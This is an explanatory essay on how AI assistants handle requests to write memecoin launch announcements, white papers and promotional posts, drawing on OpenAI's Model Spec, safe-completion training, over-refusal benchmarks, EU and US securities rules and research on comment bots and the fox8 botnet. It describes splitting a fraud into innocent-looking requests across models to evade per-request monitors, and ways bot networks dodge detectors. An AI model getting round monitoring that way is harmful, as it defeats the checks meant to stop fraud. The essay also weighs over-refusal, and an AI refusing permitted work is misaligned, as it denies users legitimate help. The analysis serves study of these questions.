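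Without such a statement, OpenAI's models are supposed to assume good intentions. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and requiring the user to justify the business ethically first counts as a violation. The example supports helping the student without a lecture on speculation. It is less useful for deciding how to treat the fraudster, because a tobacco company can operate legally with customers who know what they are buying, while his scheme depends on deceiving buyers.

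The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) describes harmful instructions as particularly challenging because they set the user's freedom against the prevention of harm. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi considers the version from a year later similar in philosophy and practice, but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The plain OTTER request is a difficult case. OpenAI acknowledged in CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* that its current models don't yet fully follow the updated Spec.

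### Judging the text instead of the person

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) proposes a way to rely less on guesses about intent. Earlier training taught models to judge whether a request was acceptable, then either answer fully or refuse. This works badly when the same question can come from a curious student or a criminal. OpenAI instead trained models to give the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits. Training multiplied a score for helpfulness by a score for safety, so an unsafe answer earned little however useful it was. A model could also earn credit for explaining what it wouldn't do and offering an alternative.

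OpenAI used this method for GPT-5. The researchers reported that it made answers safer and more helpful, and that the remaining mistakes were less severe. They reported the biggest safety gains on questions that could serve good or bad purposes.

For OTTER, this approach would give both creators an announcement containing the facts they supplied. It would leave out guaranteed profits and invented audits for both the student and the fraudster, and the assistant wouldn't have to accuse either of them. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a similar example from the new Model Spec, in which a user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family, even though the user is an ordinary customer who wants his money back. A fake testimonial is wrong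 for the same reason, so the assistant can decline to write one without deciding whether the creator is a fraud.

Safe completions work best when the danger is in the answer itself. A chemistry answer, for example, can leave out the quantities that would make it dangerous. The danger in an announcement often depends on whether its claims are true. "The pool is locked until June" is useful to buyers if the creator has locked the pool, but helps defraud them if he hasn't. An assistant that examines only its own text can catch a promise that nobody could keep, but not an ordinary factual claim that happens to be false.

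### The cost of refusing too much

An assistant could avoid helping fraudsters by refusing every request about launching a token. In the example with 100 senders, it would turn away 80 honest people to obstruct 20 fraudsters, most of whom could write the post themselves. Researchers use the term "over-refusal" for declining harmless requests.

Tests of over-refusal use harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. XSTest (2023), a set of 250 such questions, includes one about how to kill a Python process, that is, stop a program. Some models refused questions like this because of words such as "kill". OR-Bench (2024), a much larger test, found that models that refused harmful requests more often generally also refused harmless ones more often. Developers have since trained newer models to handle such questions better, so the refusal rates from those tests don't describe current assistants.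 The trade-off still applies to any rule based on how a request sounds.

Crypto slang makes keyword filters especially unreliable. A buyer who asks how to spot a rug pull, a journalist writing about a pump-and-dump, and a student whose joke coin is called RUGPULL all use words that suggest fraud, but a fraudster who wants a launch announcement has no reason to use them. Such a filter would therefore block more requests from people trying to understand or avoid fraud than from people committing it.

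### Splitting a fraud into harmless requests

A fraudster can also divide a plan into parts that look innocent. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that someone can give the difficult but harmless parts of a task to a capable model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but harmful parts to a weaker model that doesn't. A monitoring program that checks each request separately can miss the plan, so other researchers have since tested programs that read a whole series of requests.

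OTTER's promoter might ask in one chat for a script that uses forty new wallets to buy a token, and in another for an announcement that the team holds no tokens. A software tester could want the script, and a creator who holds no tokens could want the announcement, but very few honest people would want both for the same coin.

Most combinations of requests are less telling. Honest creators also ask for a logo, a white paper, a week of posts and some code, so a long list isn't evidence of fraud. A monitor would have to look for parts that contradict each other or that make sense together only in a fraud.

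The assistant would also have to see all the parts. Even one conversation can become too long for a model to read in full. According to OpenAI's October 2025 Spec, ChatGPT then drops some of the history and keeps the newest and most relevant content, so a remark about hidden wallets in the first message may be gone by the hundredth. If the remark is still there and it isn't clear whether the user has changed the subject, the model should lean towards treating it as relevant, according to the Spec. A promoter can keep any one assistant from seeing all the parts by using a different company's assistant for each, since no company then has the whole list.

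### Signals in the chat, the account and the ledger

The assistant, its developer and the public can each see different evidence. Most of it also has an innocent explanation:

| Where | What may point to fraud | What an honest person might be doing |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Asking for a claim that contradicts what he said earlier | Correcting a mistake or changing the plan |
| Chat | Asking the assistant to make up an audit or a team | Filling a draft with placeholders |
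| Account | Requesting near-identical announcements for dozens of tokens | Working for a marketing agency |
| Account | Buyers complaining to the developer about his earlier coins | Launching coins that failed honestly |
| Blockchain | Withdrawing the pools of several earlier tokens | Taking back his own deposits after nobody bought |
| Blockchain | Many new wallets buying in the first seconds | Nothing, because the buyers are outside snipers |

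An assistant with a memory may have access to some of what the user said in earlier chats. Newsroom America reports that the new Spec has a section on how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend. That section also protects privacy. According to Clubic, ChatGPT shouldn't put something a user told it privately, such as a pregnancy, into a message to other people.

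Those principles would matter if OTTER's creator had mentioned his 100 million tokens last week and now asked for an announcement saying the team holds none. The assistant shouldn't silently add his holding to the post, but it shouldn't write the false claim either. It could remind him of what he said and ask which is right. OpenAI recommends similar openness in an example that Infobae describes, where a model comparing job offers may use priorities the person mentioned before, as long as it states those assumptions and lets the person correct them.

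Patterns across an account are more useful to the developer than to the assistant. OpenAI describes the model as one layer of a system that also includes monitoring and policy enforcement. A monitoring team could notice someone launching a fiftieth coin even if every request was polite and every chat was new. It would have more trouble with an app that a company builds on OpenAI's API, because fifty coin announcements from one account might come from one fraudster or from fifty customers. The October 2025 Spec acknowledges that in such an app the assistant can't know whether there is a separate end user, or what that person sees.

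An assistant can check a token on the public ledger only if it can search online, the token exists and the user gives the right address. In *DeFiIntel*, Suzuki, Pa Pa and colleagues warn that blockchain records often lack the context needed to judge intent, while websites and social media posts tend to disappear along with the scam. They therefore archived more than 550,000 items of web and social media data for 32,144 Ethereum tokens created between September 2024 and January 2025. Their case studies found web addresses that imitated those of real projects and inconsistencies in the contract addresses that websites advertised. An assistant could check for both before helping to publicise a token that already trades.

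Software can classify tokens accurately once there is enough data about them. Suzuki and colleagues describe a model by Mazorra and colleagues that was right 99.4% of the time, using evidence such as how a token's supply was distributed and how its holders traded. Someone asking an assistant for a launch announcement usually has a token with few or no trades, so most of that evidence doesn't exist yet.

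Even a reassuring fact on the ledger may be weak evidence that a launch is honest. Mazorra and colleagues found that 90% of tokens whose creators used services such as Unicrypt to lock the pool eventually became scams. An assistant therefore shouldn't treat a locked pool as proof of honesty. The finding doesn't prove that a lock is a warning sign, however, because if 90% of tokens without a lock also became scams, a lock wouldn't be evidence either way.

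### What a question can reveal

The assistant can also ask questions. thezvi reports that under the new Spec, the model should seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. Suppose the assistant asks everyone who wants an OTTER announcement whether the team holds any tokens that the announcement doesn't mention. All 80 honest creators truthfully answer no. Two of the 20 fraudsters admit to undisclosed holdings, and the other 18 lie and answer no. Fraudsters then make up 18% of the 98 people who answered no, compared with 20% of everyone asked.

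A question therefore does little to expose someone willing to lie. It can catch a careless fraudster, or a creator who didn't realise he should disclose his holding. If the user lies, the assistant may later notice a contradiction, and any investigators who obtain the chat will have a record of the lie. But a fraudster who gets a refusal learns which answer to avoid and can give the other one in a new chat.

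An assistant's questions are more useful for getting the facts right than for detecting fraud. If it asks "Is the pool locked, and until when?", an honest creator can put the answer in the announcement, and buyers can check it on the ledger once the pool exists. Asking "Are you planning to cheat anyone?" produces nothing he can use, and it comes close to the moralising that OpenAI rejects in the tobacco example. No question can reveal a plan that the creator hasn't made yet. The student may mean everything he says, then find that his own tokens are worth $40,000 and start selling them while he tells everyone else to hold.

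### Lies that look honest

Critics can object that all these methods fail against a competent liar, who sends the same request as the honest student, gives the same answers and uses a new account. Every likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is then 1, so the assistant has only the base rate of fraud to go on.

The objection is right about that person, but many fraudsters aren't so careful. The man behind the Patriot Bait channel openly asked Gemini how much he could make from a pump-and-dump, and the scammers in Cambodia left enough in their conversations for OpenAI to work out what they were doing. An assistant that declines when someone states his plan will still obstruct people like them.

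Refusing everyone who reveals a fraudulent plan may not prevent much of the loss, because the fraudsters who hide their plans could be the ones who take the most money. Suppose that ten of the 20 fraudsters reveal their plans and would take $1,000 each, while the other ten hide theirs and would take $9,000 each. Refusing the first ten affects half of the frauds but only 10% of the money, and some of those ten will use another assistant.

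If the competent liar asks only for what an honest creator would ask for, he gets an honest creator's announcement that OTTER is live and does nothing, and he has to add the lie himself. Writing "the team holds no tokens" takes him a few seconds, so this is a small obstacle, but it also means that the assistant contributed little to the fraud. If he gives the assistant the lie as a fact, the assistant will probably include it, but buyers and prosecutors may later be able to disprove it.

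The objection is weak against declining to write the ten testimonials, because they are false however honest the sender appears. It is much stronger for a white paper, where the creator supplies many facts about a team, a budget and a product, and the assistant may be unable to check any of them.

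## Should an assistant write the white paper and launch announcement?

An assistant can reasonably write both, as long as it gets the relevant facts first and doesn't invent any that are missing. Buyers need a white paper for information that isn't on the ledger, such as who is building the project and what the buyers' money will pay for. *Investigating the Investment Behaviors in Cryptocurrency* (2019) describes white papers as the main source of information for people considering an initial coin offering. It also cites a 2017 finding that more than half of them gave no contact details. The EU now specifies what a white paper must contain.

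### What the EU requires

Under the EU's MiCA regulation, as published on EUR-Lex (2024), anyone who offers a token like OTTER to the public must be a legal person, such as a company, and must normally publish a white paper first. ESMA, the European Securities and Markets Authority, lists the required contents. They include:

- the managers, and everyone else working on the project
- past and future milestones, and the planned use of the money
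- the number of tokens the issuer is keeping
- any discounts for early buyers, and how these affect other buyers
- conflicts of interest
- the results of any audit of the technology
- the risks.

A promoter who secretly kept 100 million OTTER couldn't complete this list honestly. The white paper must also warn that the token may lose all its value and may be impossible to sell. It can't make any other claim about the token's future value, so even a sincere "we think OTTER will rise" would break the rule. Everything in it must be fair, clear and not misleading, and it must leave out nothing material. If something important changes during the sale, such as OTTER's only programmer leaving, the company must publish a corrected version.

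The company sends the white paper to a national regulator at least 20 working days before publication. The regulator doesn't approve it, and the company must say so on the first page. According to MiCA's recitals on EUR-Lex, the regulator should be able to demand changes or stop the sale.

If the white paper is misleading or incomplete, the company and its managers are liable for buyers' losses and can't exclude that liability by contract. A buyer has to show that the information was deficient and that relying on it affected his decision. This could be difficult for someone who bought OTTER because of a picture and never opened the white paper. People who buy directly from the company can also cancel the purchase within 14 days, unless the token was already trading on a platform.

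The launch announcement must be recognisable as marketing, agree with the white paper, and state that no authority has reviewed it. If the sale requires a white paper, the company can't publish the announcement before the white paper.

### Small sales and anonymous creators

Under MiCA, a company doesn't need a white paper if it raises no more than €1 million in 12 months or offers the token to fewer than 150 people in each EU country. Its marketing must still be honest. The €1 million exemption would cover most small frauds, including the Telegram traps that earned their creators $2,721 on average. A student acting alone isn't a legal person, so he couldn't use either exemption without setting up a company. He could give the tokens away, since the rules on public offers don't apply to genuinely free tokens.

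An assistant could accidentally cause its user to lose an exemption. If OTTER's announcement includes "coming soon to major exchanges" and the creator means exchanges in the EU, he has made known that he plans to seek a listing, and the exemptions no longer apply. The full rules also apply if he voluntarily writes a white paper. An assistant might add that phrase or suggest a white paper without being asked, because both are common in token launches.

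MiCA's recitals also exclude tokens with "no identifiable issuer" from the white paper rules. Bitcoin is the usual example, because its software creates new coins automatically. In ESMA's *Application of Title II requirements to CASPs operating a trading platform* (2026), the European Commission confirmed that an exchange can list such a token without a white paper. The exchange must still assess whether the token is suitable and whether it has an identifiable issuer.

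Johannes Wirtz, a partner at the law firm Bird & Bird, argues in an article for Conventus Law that this rewards memecoin creators for hiding. OTTER's creator may have to publish a white paper if he reveals his name, but perhaps nobody has to if he hides it well enough. Wirtz points out that "unidentified" doesn't mean "unidentifiable", and that neither MiCA nor the Commission explains how to tell the difference. He also doubts that courts will agree with the Commission, because recitals aren't binding and the duty to publish a white paper falls on whoever offers the token, who may not be the issuer.

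### Do white papers predict anything?

White papers appear to help projects raise money, but there is less evidence that they help buyers choose well. *Legal NLP Meets MiCAR* describes a study by Momtaz of 495 white papers, which found that projects with exaggerated white papers raised more money in less time. Two larger studies in the same survey found that projects with more distinctive white papers also raised more.

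*Technology and Cryptocurrency Valuation* (Liu, Sheng and Wang, 2021) used machine learning to score how technically sophisticated each white paper was. Tokens whose white papers scored high were more likely to succeed and less likely to be delisted later, and they performed better in the long run. Skilled teams probably write more technical white papers and also build better products, so this doesn't mean that adding technical detail improves a project.

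Farzulla (2026), in *Are Whitepaper Claims Reflected in Market Structure?*, found no detectable link between what white papers discuss and how their tokens trade. He used software to score 43 documents on how much they covered ten topics, such as privacy and data storage, and compared the scores with seven market statistics, including returns, volatility and trading volume. The match between the two was 0.280, compared with an average of 0.284 when he paired documents and tokens at random, so the real pairs matched no better than chance. But the sample was small, and in simulations that assumed the software often scored the documents wrongly, his method detected even the strongest artificial link less than 43% of the time. He also didn't test whether projects kept their promises.

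Much of the text in white papers is copied. In *Detecting Text Reuse in Cryptocurrency Whitepapers*, Morin, Vasek and Moore (2021) compared documents from 1,260 traded coins and 2,039 initial coin offerings with those of traded coins. They found that 19% of the offerings and 4% of the traded coins had documents that closely resembled those of an existing coin. About two-thirds of each group had at least moderate overlap, though the shared text was often only a legal disclaimer. Some of the close matches may be innocent, since many coins change their names between the offering and the start of trading.

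Rating sites didn't penalise the copying. Experts gave a median score of 3.3 out of 5 to offerings with heavily copied white papers and 3.2 to those with original ones.

Crowdfund Insider's *Wall Street Journal Identifies 513 “Questionable” Cryptocurrency Projects in New Report* describes a separate count, in which reporters searched 3,300 white papers for signs of fraud: plagiarised text, false team members and promises of outsize returns. They found such signs in 16%.

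All of these studies except Farzulla's examined white papers written before ChatGPT existed. A technical white paper was better evidence of a skilled team then, because an unskilled team had to pay an expert to write one or copy someone else's.

### What the assistant needs to know first

Academics with no connection to Bitcoin wrote a *Bitcoin MiCA White Paper* (2024) to see whether it could be done. Bitcoin's code, supply and history are public, so outsiders can look up most of what they need, but an assistant writing about OTTER before its launch has to get almost everything from the creator. ESMA's list is a good starting point, but it has no specific item on who can withdraw the liquidity pool, which memecoin buyers particularly need to know.

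| What to ask | Why buyers need to know | How the creator can let them check |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the supply, including friends and partners? | A large holder can sell into the pool | Publish the wallet addresses |
| Is the pool locked, and until when? | Its owner may be able to withdraw it | Link to the lock on the ledger |
| Who is on the team? | Someone has to do the promised work | Link to profiles that the members control |
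| What exists today? | A plan may never become a product | Link to the game or its code |
| What will the money pay for? | Buyers may be funding a project, or just the creator | Publish a budget and the wallet that holds the money |
| Has anyone audited the contract? | Faulty or malicious code can trap buyers | Link to the report on the auditor's own site |

The last column matters because the assistant usually can't verify the answers. If the creator claims that his team holds only 10 million tokens, the assistant can ask for the wallet address and put it in the announcement. Buyers can then watch that wallet to see whether he sells, though the address won't reveal a secret second wallet.

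The assistant doesn't need all six answers to write a joke announcement that only introduces an otter. It should ask about the text's claims and about any holding large enough to ruin buyers if sold.

If the creator doesn't know an answer, the assistant can help him find it. If he won't share it, the draft should make the gap clear with a sentence such as "We are anonymous" or "We haven't disclosed how many tokens we hold." A creator can have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as fear of robbery, and buyers can decide whether to accept the risk. The creator might delete the sentence before publishing, but then he has chosen to hide the information himself.

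The assistant should decline if someone launching a coin wants wording that conceals facts about it, such as "community-owned" when they hold half of it. It also shouldn't write a complete white paper for someone who is raising money for a game but won't say who is building it. It can instead provide an outline and a list of what is missing.

### The OTTER announcement, claim by claim

Suppose OTTER's creator has made 200 million tokens, put half in the liquidity pool and kept the rest. He has locked the pool until 30 June. A friend has programmed one level of an otter game. Nobody has audited the contract. The creator gives the assistant these facts and a draft announcement, and asks it to make the draft more exciting.

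| Sentence in the draft | Type | What the assistant should write |
|---|---|---|
| "OTTER is live on Solana, with a supply of 200 million." | Verifiable fact | The same, with the contract address |
| "Our chief executive is an otter. We pay him in clams." | Evident joke | The same |
| "He is the best-looking animal in crypto." | Opinion | The same |
| "Buy now and you'll have ten times your money by Friday." | Promise of profit | "The price could fall to zero, so only spend what you can afford to lose." |
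| "The team holds no tokens." | Falsehood | "We hold 100 million tokens and may sell them at any time." |
| "We've locked the pool forever." | Falsehood | "We've locked the pool until 30 June. After that we can withdraw it." |
| "Top security experts have audited our contract." | Falsehood | "Nobody has audited our contract." |
| "We put 100 million tokens straight into the pool." | True but misleading | "We put half the supply into the pool and kept the other half." |
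| "Our game launches in March." | Plan stated as fact | "You can play one level today. We hope to add more in March, but we might not finish." |

An assistant can't make a promise of profit honest by rewording it, because nobody knows what the token's price will be. It has to replace the promise with a different statement. It can still make the announcement more exciting through the jokes, the story and the description of the game.

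A joke can also contain a real claim. Buyers won't believe that an otter runs the company, but they may take "our otter swears he'll never dump his bags" to mean that the team won't sell. If they might, the sentence is misleading, even as a joke. Opinions can be dishonest too. A creator who writes "we believe OTTER is worth holding for years" while planning to sell on Monday is lying about what he believes.

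The corrected announcement will probably attract fewer buyers, mainly because of the 100 million tokens. The creator can improve it by changing the launch itself. If he locks his own tokens for a year or gives up his claim on the pool, the assistant can truthfully say so.

### A roadmap can change the token's legal status

US guidance gives creators a reason to leave out information that buyers would want. A coin sold without promises can remain a collectible, but a detailed plan to raise its price may make the sale an investment contract under the Howey test. Croke Fairchild calls this a "perverse incentive to disclose less pre-sale".

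The wording of a white paper or launch announcement matters more than it used to. According to Pillsbury, the analysis often depended on whether a network had become decentralised enough, but the agencies now focus more on the issuer's promises.

An assistant can make such a promise by accident. Suppose a creator with no plans for OTTER asks for a professional-looking white paper. Because professional white papers often have roadmaps, the assistant writes that the team will hire three developers in January, release a game in June and spend a fifth of the game's income on buying back tokens. The creator skims the paper and publishes it. He has now promised work that nobody intends to do, and the paper includes the kind of timetable, staffing and route to profit that can turn a sale into an investment contract. The assistant could have avoided both problems by leaving out the roadmap and describing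 only the otter.

The assistant should include a roadmap only if the team already has one. If it does, the assistant should warn the team that publishing the roadmap could make the sale a securities offering, and recommend seeing a lawyer first. It shouldn't help the team hide the plan, because a team that intends to spend buyers' money on a game but writes "we have no plans" is deceiving them about where the money will go.

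In the EU, a MiCA white paper must include the project's milestones and the planned use of funds, the same details most likely to create an investment contract in the US. A team selling to buyers in both places may have to register the US sale, find an exemption or exclude American buyers, because rewording the white paper can't resolve the conflict.

### Refuse, draft as asked, or draft what the facts support

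| | Student with a joke coin | Game team that exaggerates | Promoter with a hidden holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Writes it himself or gives up | Publishes its own exaggerated draft | Writes or copies a post |
| Draft as asked | Gets a good post | Gets a polished post with false claims | Gets a polished post with his lies in it |
| Draft only supported claims and state the risks | Gets a good post with a short warning | Gets an accurate post and learns what is missing | Gets a post without the lies he has revealed, and can add them back |

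The assistant's choice matters most for the game team, which isn't trying to cheat anyone but has written "audited" because other launches do. If the assistant refuses, buyers still see the false claim. If it drafts as asked, the claim becomes more convincing, and the team may be liable for it. Correcting the draft helps both the team and its buyers.

The third response is only a modest obstacle for the promoter, but refusal would do little more to stop him. Refusal is the better choice once someone has revealed a plan to deceive buyers or insists on keeping a claim he has admitted is false.

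With the third response, honest users have to answer questions before they get a draft. The assistant can reduce this burden by writing the draft immediately from what it has and marking the gaps.

### Does an honest white paper make a bad project look good?

Critics could object that buyers judge a white paper by its appearance, so a polished one helps a bad project even if every sentence is true. Suppose that there are 100 good projects and 100 bad ones. Before language models, 80 of the good ones and 20 of the bad ones could produce a competent white paper, so a buyer who saw one had an 80% chance of looking at a good project. With assistants, 95 of the good ones and 90 of the bad ones can do it, and the chance falls to 51%. Buyers who still trust a competent white paper as much as before will overpay for bad projects. (These numbers are invented.)

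The objection that polish can mislead buyers is correct, but one assistant's refusal wouldn't make polish a reliable sign of a good project again. Bad projects could use another assistant or copy an existing white paper, as many did before 2021. Buyers are better protected if they judge a project by the wallet addresses and the playable game instead of the prose.

An honest white paper also gives buyers reasons to stay away. "We hold half the supply and may sell it at any time" is a warning even when it is well written. But this works only if buyers read it, and some will see 30 pages with diagrams and assume that a serious company is behind them. The assistant should therefore match the document to the project. A joke coin needs a page at most, and a paper for two friends who have built one level of a game shouldn't make them sound like a large company. The paper should disclose the team's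 holding near the top, because few people will reach a risk section on page 28.

The objection is strongest when a white paper is used to raise a lot of money and relies on claims that nobody outside the team can check. A creator may claim that eight engineers have spent two years on OTTER's game but offer no names, code or demonstration. A polished account of their work could persuade people to pay for a game that doesn't exist. Before writing that account, the assistant should ask the creator for something that buyers can examine. If the creator has nothing to show, the assistant should state in the white paper that he has provided no evidence of the team or the game.

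## When do community posts become deception?

A community post is deceptive when it misleads readers about the token, about who is speaking, or about why that person is speaking. An assistant can fix a false claim about OTTER's pool by rewording it, but rewording can't fix a post that misrepresents who is speaking. "I love this otter" makes no claim about the token, but it still misleads readers if the supposed speaker doesn't exist.

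### What a fan is worth to a memecoin

OTTER's price depends on whether other people want it, and buyers look for signs of that on social media. They have no way to test the token itself, whereas someone who buys a kettle because of fake reviews finds out the same day whether it boils water. *MemeChain* cites research finding that social media sentiment directly drove memecoin prices. Mongardini and Mei cite studies finding that pump announcements typically brought their organisers returns of about 65%, mostly at the expense of unsuspecting investors.

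Someone who buys OTTER is paying mostly for other people's interest in it. Forty fake fans therefore misrepresent most of what the buyer is getting, whereas forty fake kettle reviews only give buyers bad evidence about the kettle.

### Fake comments on Pump.fun

Anyone with a Solana wallet can comment on a coin's Pump.fun page, and sellers of trading bots offer programs that fill the page with praise from many wallets. In *Decompose Market Manipulation Strategies*, Ding, Luo and Xu tried to separate the effect of these comments from the effects of hidden buying and wash trading. They sampled 6,000 coins, half launched before Donald Trump's memecoin appeared on 17 January 2025 and half after. They oversampled coins that had graduated, then weighted the results to match the real mix of launches.

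They looked for four tactics:

- **Hidden buying by the creator.** Another wallet bought in the same block (batch of transactions) that created the coin. Solana has no public queue of pending transactions, so an outsider couldn't have reacted in time. This test misses creators who spread their purchases over later blocks.
- **Sniping.** A wallet bought within the next five blocks, or about two seconds.
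- **Wash trading.** A wallet kept buying and selling identical amounts and ended with almost the same holding.
- **Comment bots.** GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, judged that a bot had written at least one of the coin's comments.

The test for comment bots is the least reliable. The researchers gave the model bot comments from a YouTube advertisement for a comment bot, along with comments they judged to be human. The bot samples included "send it to the moon", which a real fan might write, and "Dev is selling", which could be a truthful warning. The model was therefore matching comments to short slogans without context, some of them hostile, and couldn't confirm who had posted the comments.

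For each tactic, the table compares coins that had it with coins that didn't, after adjusting for the other three tactics. The middle columns convert the study's logarithms into ordinary ratios.

| Tactic | Share of coins | Peak price relative to launch | Number of traders | Time from peak to collapse | Creator's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden buying | 24% | 12% higher | 42% more | 24% shorter | $161 more |
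| Sniping | 84% | 5% higher | 43% more | No clear difference | $54 less |
| Wash trading | 4% | 72% higher | 4.3 times as many | 14 times as long | $432 more |
| Comment bots | 26% | 28% higher | 70% more | 2.2 times as long | $6 more |

(The profit figures come from a separate calculation that took one tactic at a time.)

Coins with flagged comments rose higher and took longer to collapse, but the comments may not have caused this. A coin that lasts longer and attracts more people collects more comments, and one flagged comment was enough to put a coin in the comment-bot group. Among coins that graduated, those with flagged comments had taken about three times as long to do so, which fits this explanation. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading*, found the same association using more than one flagged comment as the cutoff. Two of the researchers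 worked on both studies, and both used 6,000 Pump.fun coins, so the second adds little independent support.

To get closer to cause and effect, Ding and his co-authors found the minute in which each coin's first flagged comment appeared. They compared its trader numbers in the half hour before and after with those of coins of the same age that never had a flagged comment. The number of traders rose by about 116%. The same method gave a 98% rise for wash trading. This is better evidence than the table, though something else could still have caused both the comment and the rise. For example, if an influencer mentions a coin, fifty people may arrive at once, and one of them may write "send it to the moon".

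Comment bots double the number of traders, but creators made only about $138 on coins with flagged comments, compared with $132 on coins without them, before paying for any bot. Everyone else lost an average of just under $6 in both cases. Ding and colleagues suggest that wash trading pays better because every trade moves a coin to Pump.fun's front page, while people see a comment only after opening the coin's page. Another possible explanation is that people other than the creator, such as early buyers who wanted to sell, ran many of the comment bots.

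These results concern slogans. A language model can give each fake fan a name, a history and an opinion about yesterday's news, but the study didn't measure whether doing so persuades more people than slogans alone.

### The fox8 botnet

Fox8 was an early network of this kind, made up of fake accounts whose operator posted ChatGPT's refusals without checking them. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched Twitter for "as an ai language model" and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. In a sample of 100 accounts, 76 probably belonged to people sharing something ChatGPT had told them. Some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, and a search for those links led the researchers to 1,140 accounts. They named the network fox8 after one of the sites.

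The accounts used stolen selfies, and most of their profiles mentioned crypto or blockchains. They followed, answered and retweeted one another. Most of the hashtags and outside accounts they promoted also concerned crypto. The three websites copied articles from established publishers and urged visitors to install suspicious software. The study shows how someone ran such a network, but it doesn't describe a token launch, count any victims or show what the network earned.

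The available detectors did badly. Botometer, a program that scores how automated an account looks, rated almost all of the fox8 accounts as human. OpenAI's detector of AI-written text did better when Yang and Menczer averaged its scores over each account's tweets, separating the bots fairly well from an equal number of human accounts. But the same cutoff flagged 815 of 1,986 ordinary Twitter accounts. Yang and Menczer inspected the 250 highest-scoring of these and found only a few that looked suspicious. Some of the others had scored highly for tweets as short as "thank you". OpenAI withdrew the detector later that year because it wasn't accurate enough.

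### Detecting coordinated accounts in 2026

Detectors are unreliable on single posts, so researchers often look for groups of accounts that share the same links, use the same wording or post within seconds of one another. *TeleTwin* (2026), a study of Telegram, points out that language models make it easy to remove much of this overlap by paraphrasing or translating each message. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites evidence that coordinated accounts now also adjust their posting intervals and imitate the language of real communities. It proposes looking for changes in how an account behaves over time.

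Many operators don't bother with such precautions. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) identified 734,173 coordinated Chinese-language accounts active in Japanese-language X. Most of their activity was commercial and crudely automated, and X had already suspended 96.8% of the accounts when the researchers checked. But that rate covers only accounts the researchers could recognise as coordinated. Forty fake OTTER fans with well-written posts and different habits might escape both the researchers and X.

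Language models can also help detect covert networks by analysing patterns across accounts and languages, according to *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), a survey of the field. But *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) warns that memes and viral trends can synchronise people's behaviour without anyone directing it. Memecoin fans repeat one another's slogans for fun, so a detector that looks for repetition may flag a real community and miss a fake one.

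Each Pump.fun comment comes from a wallet, so an investigator can check whether one person funded all forty wallets. Posts on X have no such public trail, although X can see which devices and networks the accounts use.

An assistant may be better able to recognize the deception than any of these detectors. The forty fans look like strangers on X, but the assistant may have been asked to create them all in one request. A promoter can split that request across separate chats, but will then find it harder to keep the fans' stories consistent.

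### Five requests for OTTER posts

| Request | Who readers think is speaking | Where falsehood can enter |
|---|---|---|
| One post under the founder's name | The founder | In what he says about OTTER |
| Ten versions for a scheduled campaign | The founder, ten times | In claims that are out of date when they appear, or in posting from ten accounts |
| Templates for real fans | People who hold OTTER and like it | In experiences the fans haven't had, or rewards they don't mention |
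| Posts for paid promoters | Someone giving an independent opinion | In hiding the payment |
| Forty invented buyers | Forty people | In the speakers themselves |

When a founder posts under his own name, readers know he wants people to buy his coin and can take that into account. He can therefore call his coin, OTTER, "the finest animal on Solana." The assistant only needs to check the post's factual claims, as it would in a launch announcement.

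A founder may ask an assistant for ten versions of a post to schedule in advance. Companies schedule posts all the time, and rewording a message doesn't make it false, but a scheduled post can be misleading by the time it's published. If the founder writes "500 holders already!" on Monday for publication on Friday, he doesn't yet know whether it will be true. Posts urging people to hold can also keep going out while he sells. The assistant can leave out numbers that will change and suggest that he cancel the remaining posts before selling. It should also ask which account will publish them, because using ten accounts could make one person look like ten supporters.

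A real fan can honestly post from a template, as people do when they sign a petition that someone else wrote. But a template that says "I've held OTTER since day one and doubled my money" would be false for most fans who post it. The assistant can instead write prompts, such as "Tell people why you bought OTTER", or leave blanks for details that only the fan knows. Fans who receive tokens from the creator for posting are paid promoters and should say so.

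Paying someone to praise a coin needn't deceive anyone if readers know about the payment. The assistant should disclose the payment in the first line of each draft, so that the promoter would have to delete it deliberately to leave it out. It should decline if the creator asks it to make a paid post look spontaneous.

AI developers' usage policies ban requests for posts from invented buyers, and no edit would make such posts honest. For a token called OTTER, the assistant could instead offer, for example, forty otters with names and grievances who all appear on the token's official account. Readers would understand that these are characters.

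A request for "thirty short comments in different voices" could belong almost anywhere in this list. Asking who will post them usually shows where it belongs. A user could lie and say that thirty friends will, but the assistant can respond to that answer by writing templates with blanks, which are less useful to a liar than finished testimonials.

### Paid promotion when the token is a security

If OTTER is sold as a security, section 17(b) of the Securities Act applies to its paid promoters. According to White & Case, anyone an issuer pays to promote a security must disclose the nature, source and amount of the payment. Holland & Knight's *Tout, Tout, Let It All Out* (2023) explains that Congress had in mind newspaper articles that looked like unbiased opinion but were paid for.

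These cases are relatively easy to bring because the SEC doesn't have to prove that the promoter meant to defraud anyone, as Carlton Fields' *Social Media Influencers Take Center Stage* points out. In 2023 Paul Pierce, a former basketball player, settled SEC charges over a token called EMAX. The SEC said he had promoted it without disclosing that he had been paid more than $244,000 worth of EMAX, and had posted a screenshot of an account that held much more EMAX than he owned.

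A vague disclosure may not be enough. Securities Lawyer 101 (2026) warns promoters against writing that they "may have been compensated" when they know the amount. A better line for OTTER would be "The OTTER team gave me 1 million OTTER, worth about 16 SOL today, for this post, and I may sell them." Even with that disclosure, the post can break anti-fraud rules if the rest of it is misleading.

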